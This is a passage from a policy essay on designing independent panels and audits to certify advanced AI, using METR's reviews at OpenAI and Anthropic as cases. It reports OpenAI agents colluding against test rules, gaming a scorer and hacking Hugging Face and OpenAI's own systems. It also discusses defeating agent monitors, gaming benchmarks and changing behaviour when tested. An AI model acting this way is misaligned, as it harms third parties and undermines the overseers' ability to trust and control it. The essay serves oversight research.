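All three panels seek balance mainly by country, and the EU and UN panels also consider gender. None reserves seats by members' views on the questions that most divide the field, such as how likely AI is to escape human control and how soon it could happen. A panel could draw members from 40 countries and still leave out one side of that debate, particularly if the members trained at the same few universities. Choosing members by opinion has its own dangers, but a modest alternative is to ask candidates a few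 standard forecasting questions and publish the spread of answers without names. Outsiders could then compare the panel with surveys of the field.

### Which remedies the schemes use

Most of the schemes rely on conflict-of-interest rules and some form of balance. None selects auditors or panel members by lot or requires opponents to design a test together. Several refer to standards, but none specifies in advance what result would show that an advanced system is safe.

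| Scheme | Conflict-of-interest exclusion | Balance or random draw | Adversarial collaboration | Red-team review | Registered evidence standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Partly: no pay that depends on results, but the audited company may pay | Partly: rival companies' engineers and safety experts in working groups | No | No | Partly: public criteria for auditors, no pass mark for AI systems |
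| California AB 1405 | Yes, though auditors may join the company after the audit | No | No | No | Partly: auditors must list the standards they use |
| White House accord | "Independent" auditor, not defined | No | No | Partly: an outside auditor checks the company's controls | Partly: companies write their own minimum standards |
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Yes: covers ownership, other business and pay that depends on results | Partly: several evaluators with different expertise | No | Partly: evaluators examine the company's own practices | No |
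| EU scientific panel | Yes: independence from AI providers and public declarations | By gender and geography | No | No | No |
| UN scientific panel | Mainly disclosure | By gender and geography, with at most two members per country or employer | No | No | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Affiliations listed | By country, on the advisory panel | No | Partly: outside reviewers comment on drafts | No |

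## Independent reviews of AI companies and what each remedy would change

AI companies already let some outsiders examine them, on terms the two sides negotiate. METR, a nonprofit that now has staff working inside Anthropic, carried out two of the most detailed reviews of 2026, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. Its reviewers took no fee and were willing to contradict the companies. But each company decided what the reviewers could see and could remove confidential material from what they published.

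### The inquiry into OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents found a way to message one another during a hacking test in which they were supposed to work separately. Roughly 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to fool the test's scoring system. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the attack but limited the dates they could examine, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

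Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spoke with nine researchers in some depth and worked from about 1,300 records of what the agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 records it had selected. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much fuller set.

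The agreed scope left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. It also kept the investigators from pursuing one OpenAI researcher's remark that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from one another. METR thinks such inquiries need the power to search training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

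OpenAI could remove any non-public information from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* except the general terms of the inquiry. It allowed only 30 direct quotes from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased other passages. They say nothing important to their conclusions is missing, apart from redactions they point out. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the report blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

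The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. Stan (2026) points out in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the model they used to analyse the attack came from the same family as the models that carried it out. The investigators relied heavily on this model because nobody could have read so many records in the time available, and they admit they could not rule out that it misled them.

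METR could have paid for the $400,000 in credits itself. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and $400,000 is less than 1% of that. But OpenAI also raised the investigators' usage limit tenfold and supplied a version of its model without the usual restrictions. An evaluator that pays for its own usage would still need the company's permission for such access.

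Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this pressure affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A ban on payment would not reduce this kind of pressure.

### The assessment of Anthropic's research

METR's second inquiry examined whether AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, again without payment but with free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it saw, which included computing use, test scores for unreleased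 models and forecasts for a future one. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the company's own index of test scores, improvement had sped up by a factor of 1.9, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

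Readers cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed information was confidential and could accelerate other AI developers. METR kept the right to say that there were redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

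Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair, since details that helped rivals move faster might increase the danger METR was investigating. Any company would also want to hide such details from competitors. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second evaluator should read the full version and report whether it reaches the same conclusion. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the evidence, which would be slower but would not need the company's consent.

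The same inquiry produced METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold, a doubling in the pace of progress because of AI. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public wording was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to two.

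METR had already criticised Anthropic in May, saying that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey (METR, 2026). Anthropic later gave METR more access, which is encouraging, though another company might respond differently.

The terms have varied even at Anthropic. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Akinai (2026, in Japanese) reports that the access Anthropic announced that month covers six METR staff and gives the company no veto over their published risk analysis. The power to redact also matters, because an evaluator free to publish its verdict may still be unable to publish its reasons.

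### METR's funding and outlook

METR gets most of its income from donations by foundations and individuals, and a small part from a contract with the EU's AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, apart from free use of their models, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its policy is to avoid conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose in its reports any that remain.

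These rules don't cover opinions. METR's mission statement says that humanity could lose control of AI systems, so someone who thinks the danger is remote may suspect it of bias. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the July models was low. Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators in the OpenAI inquiry, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The result therefore surprised at least some of the people a critic might accuse of wanting it.

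### Why AI is harder than drugs or chimneys

Few people can judge the most advanced AI systems, and AI companies compete to hire those who can. Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, explains that METR has to bid against AI companies for staff. Haggstrom, in *The situation we are in*, quotes a statement that METR and similar groups feel "woefully under-resourced" for the number of assessments that companies and governments want. AI companies commonly pay their staff partly in shares, so many specialists also have a financial stake in a company's success.

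Findings also go out of date quickly. METR published its verdict on the models of 15 July in November, when it had already evaluated a newer one, Claude Opus 5.5. Its research on programmers dated just as quickly. A trial in early 2025 found that experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI. A year later, METR (2026) thought AI was probably more helpful to developers than it had been, though its follow-up data were too weak to show by how much.

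Experts have not agreed on a test of safety either. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on published tests because its training taught it to pass them. She adds that companies' claims about this risk are mostly too vague to verify. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even measuring what a system can do is becoming harder.

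### Who would remain after exclusion

Nobody seems to have counted the people qualified to certify an advanced AI system. METR's website lists 27 technical staff, and Stan reports that the EU appointed 60 independent experts in June, though many of them probably specialise in other things. As a rough estimate, suppose 300 people in the world could judge whether a system is likely to escape human control. If 200 of them work for the developers or own their shares, a rule against both leaves 100. If 60 of those depend on a developer for research money, free computing or early access to models, a rule against every tie leaves 40.

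If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord needed its own panel of eleven, there would be 66 seats to fill. A pool of 100 people would be enough, at least on paper, but with a pool of 40, some people would have to sit on more than one panel. The stricter rule would also exclude METR, whose staff have seen more of the companies' internal evidence than almost any other outsiders.

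The better rule is therefore to exclude employees, shareholders and anyone doing paid work for a developer, but to let people with free credits serve once they have declared the credits. The ban on shares should cover every leading developer, because a lenient decision about one company sets a precedent that helps the others. Former employees may be unable to sell their shares quickly if the company is not yet listed on a stock exchange, but they could still explain the technology to the panel without voting.

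Panels should exclude people with a stake in either outcome. Someone employed by a group that campaigns for a permanent ban has a stake in refusal, just as a company's employee has a stake in approval. A scientist who has only expressed doubts or confidence should remain eligible.

### Who assigns and pays the auditors

Auditors gather much of the evidence a panel would use, so their incentives matter as much as the panel members'. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors, fund them through industry fees and assign each audit. This would end the arrangement in which a company picks its own auditor, as in the Gujarat pollution audits.

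The proposal's main weakness is that companies would choose whether to join and pay. A company that expected a bad report could stay out unless customers, insurers or the law required an audit. The Federation also worries about growing partisan influence over US agencies. The clearinghouse would be exposed to it too, because an official who controlled accreditation could keep out critical auditors without interfering with how auditors are assigned.

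| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews | Donors, with free computing from the company | The company, by inviting METR | The company may not invite it again |
| Ordinary commercial audit | The company | The company | The auditor may lose a client |
| The Federation's clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | The clearinghouse | Companies can stay out; auditors need accreditation |
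| Compulsory levy | Every large developer, through a public fund | A public body, by lot | The government may lean on the public body |

Donations keep company money out, but they may not cover regular audits of every developer. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes the opposite view from METR and argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in older industries. A compulsory levy would provide that pay without letting companies choose who receives it.

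With so few auditors, drawing one at random offers weak protection. If two of five accredited firms are lenient, a company has a 40% chance of getting a lenient one. If the public body draws two firms for each audit and publishes both reports, the chance that both are lenient falls to 10%. One honest report is usually enough to alert a panel, though the second firm roughly doubles the cost.

A third team could then repeat a random sample of the tests. That team would need the exact system that the first two examined, so the company would have to keep an unaltered copy. Otherwise, it could answer any unfavorable finding by saying that it had since updated the model.

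### Disputes that opponents could test

Optimists and pessimists can test narrower disagreements about existing AI systems, but they can't run an experiment to find out whether some future system will seize power.

One dispute is over how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Kwa acknowledges in an analysis of the question that METR's own staff disagree about it. If half of a researcher's time goes to work other than coding that AI cannot speed up, even instant coding would at most double their output. Opponents could each predict how long similar teams would take to finish the same projects with this year's AI and with last year's. They would first have to agree on how to record the time, because METR found its own records unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

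The Hugging Face attack suggests another test. An estimated 30% to 40% of the targets in the hacking exercise were impossible to break into by the permitted method, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. An optimist and a pessimist could each write down how often they expect a new system to break the rules on several hundred new tasks of this kind, then run the test. If the optimist says 1% and the pessimist says 20%, at least one forecast will be far from the result.

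The two sides could also test Cotra's worry about gamed benchmarks by each writing half of a set of secret safety tests. A system that did much worse on these than on the published ones would have learned to pass tests rather than to behave well. Good scores on both would be weaker evidence in the company's favor, since a capable system may notice that it is being tested and change its behavior. The two sides should therefore agree beforehand on what would count as a sign that it had done so.

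These experiments would replace some vague claims about a particular system with numbers that both sides had accepted as relevant, though they would not show a regulator how likely a catastrophe is. They could take weeks, whereas the consciousness project took years.

### What outside critics need

Red-team review already works well on narrow technical questions. METR's *Updates* describe two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which one or two people spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. Both exercises found new weaknesses. The company's engineers can repeat a successful attack themselves, so the result doesn't depend much on whether they trust the attacker. The technical panels of 1976 had the same advantage over Team B.

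A broader critique, such as one claiming that the company has underestimated the overall risk, needs more protection. The critics should be able to ask for any data the company's own risk staff can see, and a regulator should settle disputes over scope. The company may have good reasons to redact material, but someone outside the company should judge each reason within a fixed number of days.

Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators too and companies cannot easily get away with hiring friendly ones. The redactions at Anthropic show how hard this is. When evidence cannot be published, the closest substitute is to show it to a rival evaluator.

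AI companies currently choose their own critics. OpenAI chose well when it invited METR and Redwood, but it could have chosen others. If a regulator made the choice, it should pick critics who expect different things, to avoid repeating the mistake made with Team B in 1976. One team could look for dangers the auditors missed, and another for tests that made the system look worse than it is.

### Company thresholds as registered standards

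Several AI companies have published thresholds at which they say their models would need stronger safeguards. These thresholds are the industry's closest equivalent to registered evidence standards, and Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research has now been tested in practice.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI could plausibly be the cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors in documents for its planned share sale that it might imminently meet this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thought Anthropic already had. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold,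 based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

The published threshold helped, because outsiders could compare METR's estimate with a number the company chose in advance. But the rule, at least as Cotra summarises it, does not specify how to treat uncertainty. Suppose METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 measures exactly what the policy means by progress. The threshold would not be met if the rule required strong evidence of a doubling, because the interval starts well below two, but it would be met if the rule assumed a doubling unless there was strong evidence against it, because the interval extends well above two. Someone could therefore get the answer they wanted by choosing the burden of proof after seeing the data.

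Counting expectations as well as observations is sensible for an early warning, because waiting for proof may take too long. But whether the threshold has been met then depends partly on expectations that only the company knows. Anthropic could fix this by giving a regulator dated forecasts of its next models' performance, which the regulator would later compare with the results. If a company repeatedly forecast slow progress and achieved fast progress, the regulator would soon stop trusting its forecasts.

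The company can also revise the standard. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. Disclosing these changes is good practice, but the company that wrote the new thresholds also judged whether it had crossed them. An outside body should at least approve such changes and report the result under both the old and new thresholds.

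An outside check is useful against exaggeration as well as concealment, because companies don't always want to deny that they have crossed a threshold. Investors may welcome the news that a company's AI is speeding up its research, even if regulators find it alarming.

### One certification from start to finish

Suppose a law requires a company to get approval before using a new AI system to run much of its research. A regulator convenes a panel of eleven experts. The company wants a quick approval, and well-funded campaigners want a refusal regardless of the evidence.

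| Stage | Safeguard | What the company might try | What the campaign might try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | Exclude employees, shareholders and paid campaigners | Fund promising researchers years in advance | Have every past contact with the industry treated as a conflict |
| Selection | Stratified draw, held once in public | Nominate allies who present themselves as moderates | Do the same |
| Charge | Registered standard with a third answer, "not yet known" | Ask whether there is proof of danger | Ask whether there is proof of safety |
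| Evidence | Two auditors drawn by lot; tests that opponents designed together; two red teams | Train the system on the expected tests; withhold failures | Demand tests that no system could pass |
| Payment | Equal fees from a compulsory levy | Hint at jobs or contracts afterwards | Offer grants or speaking fees afterwards |
| Vote | Threshold fixed in law before the draw | Lobby for a simple majority | Lobby for near-unanimity |
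| Publication | Vote count, both sides' reasons and a neutral decision on redactions | Call embarrassing findings trade secrets | Leak the most alarming passages early |

The pool has 100 people left after exclusion. Each answers a few standard questions about the risks of AI. The regulator then fills two seats from the 20 most worried people, two from the 20 least worried and seven from the 60 in between. If approval requires nine of the 11 votes, a plain draw could easily have given the most worried fifth the three seats needed to block it. The stratified draw prevents that, unless some candidates hide their views to get into the middle group. The regulator can make this harder by comparing candidates' answers with their public statements.

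Before testing starts, the panel sets a standard the system must meet. It might require the company's monitoring to miss fewer than 1% of the system's attempts to do something forbidden. The auditors would then stage 300 such attempts, and the monitoring would have to catch every one. Monitoring that missed 1% of attempts would have only about a 5% chance of catching all 300. The campaign might demand a miss rate below one in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 attempts to test. The company might accept the 1% figure but press for attempts that are easy to spot, so a joint team of optimists and pessimists should design the attempts and keep them secret until the test.

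The two auditors submit separate reports, and a red team challenges the arguments on each side. The company must list every relevant safety test it has run, including those the system failed. A false list would be grounds for refusing certification, which gives the company a better reason to be honest than a general promise of openness would.

The voting rule strongly affects how often the panel certifies both safe and dangerous systems. In a bad case, the two most worried members always vote no and the two least worried always vote yes. If the other seven each judge correctly 70% of the time and err independently, a nine-vote rule would certify only 8% of safe systems, since all seven would have to vote yes, and about 0.02% of dangerous ones. A seven-vote rule would certify 65% of safe systems and 3% of dangerous ones, and a simple majority of six would certify 87% and 13%. Real errors would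 overlap, particularly if all seven members relied on the same flawed test, so the chance of approving a dangerous system would be higher than these figures.

Legislators should choose the rule, because the choice depends on how much risk the public should bear, which is not a technical question. They should choose it before anyone knows who is on the panel.

Members may not take money from the company or the campaign for two years after the vote. In such a small field, this rule would deter some good candidates, so members should be paid well from the levy. The panel publishes its decision with the number of votes on each side, and the regulator gives the unredacted version to an evaluator who took no part in the decision.

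The certificate names the exact version of the system the auditors tested. It expires after a fixed period, or earlier if the company retrains the system or gives it important new capabilities. The standard has to define a significant change in advance, because the company will want to call its next model a minor update and the campaign will want a new review after every bug fix.

If a review takes eleven weeks, as METR's assessment of Anthropic did, and the company replaces the system every thirteen, the certificate will be current for about two weeks. The regulator would do better to draw a panel for a fixed term, place auditors inside the company while it trains the system, and repeat only the decisive tests on the finished version. Auditors who stay for months may grow friendly with the people they are checking, so the regulator should rotate them between companies and have a new team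 run the final tests.
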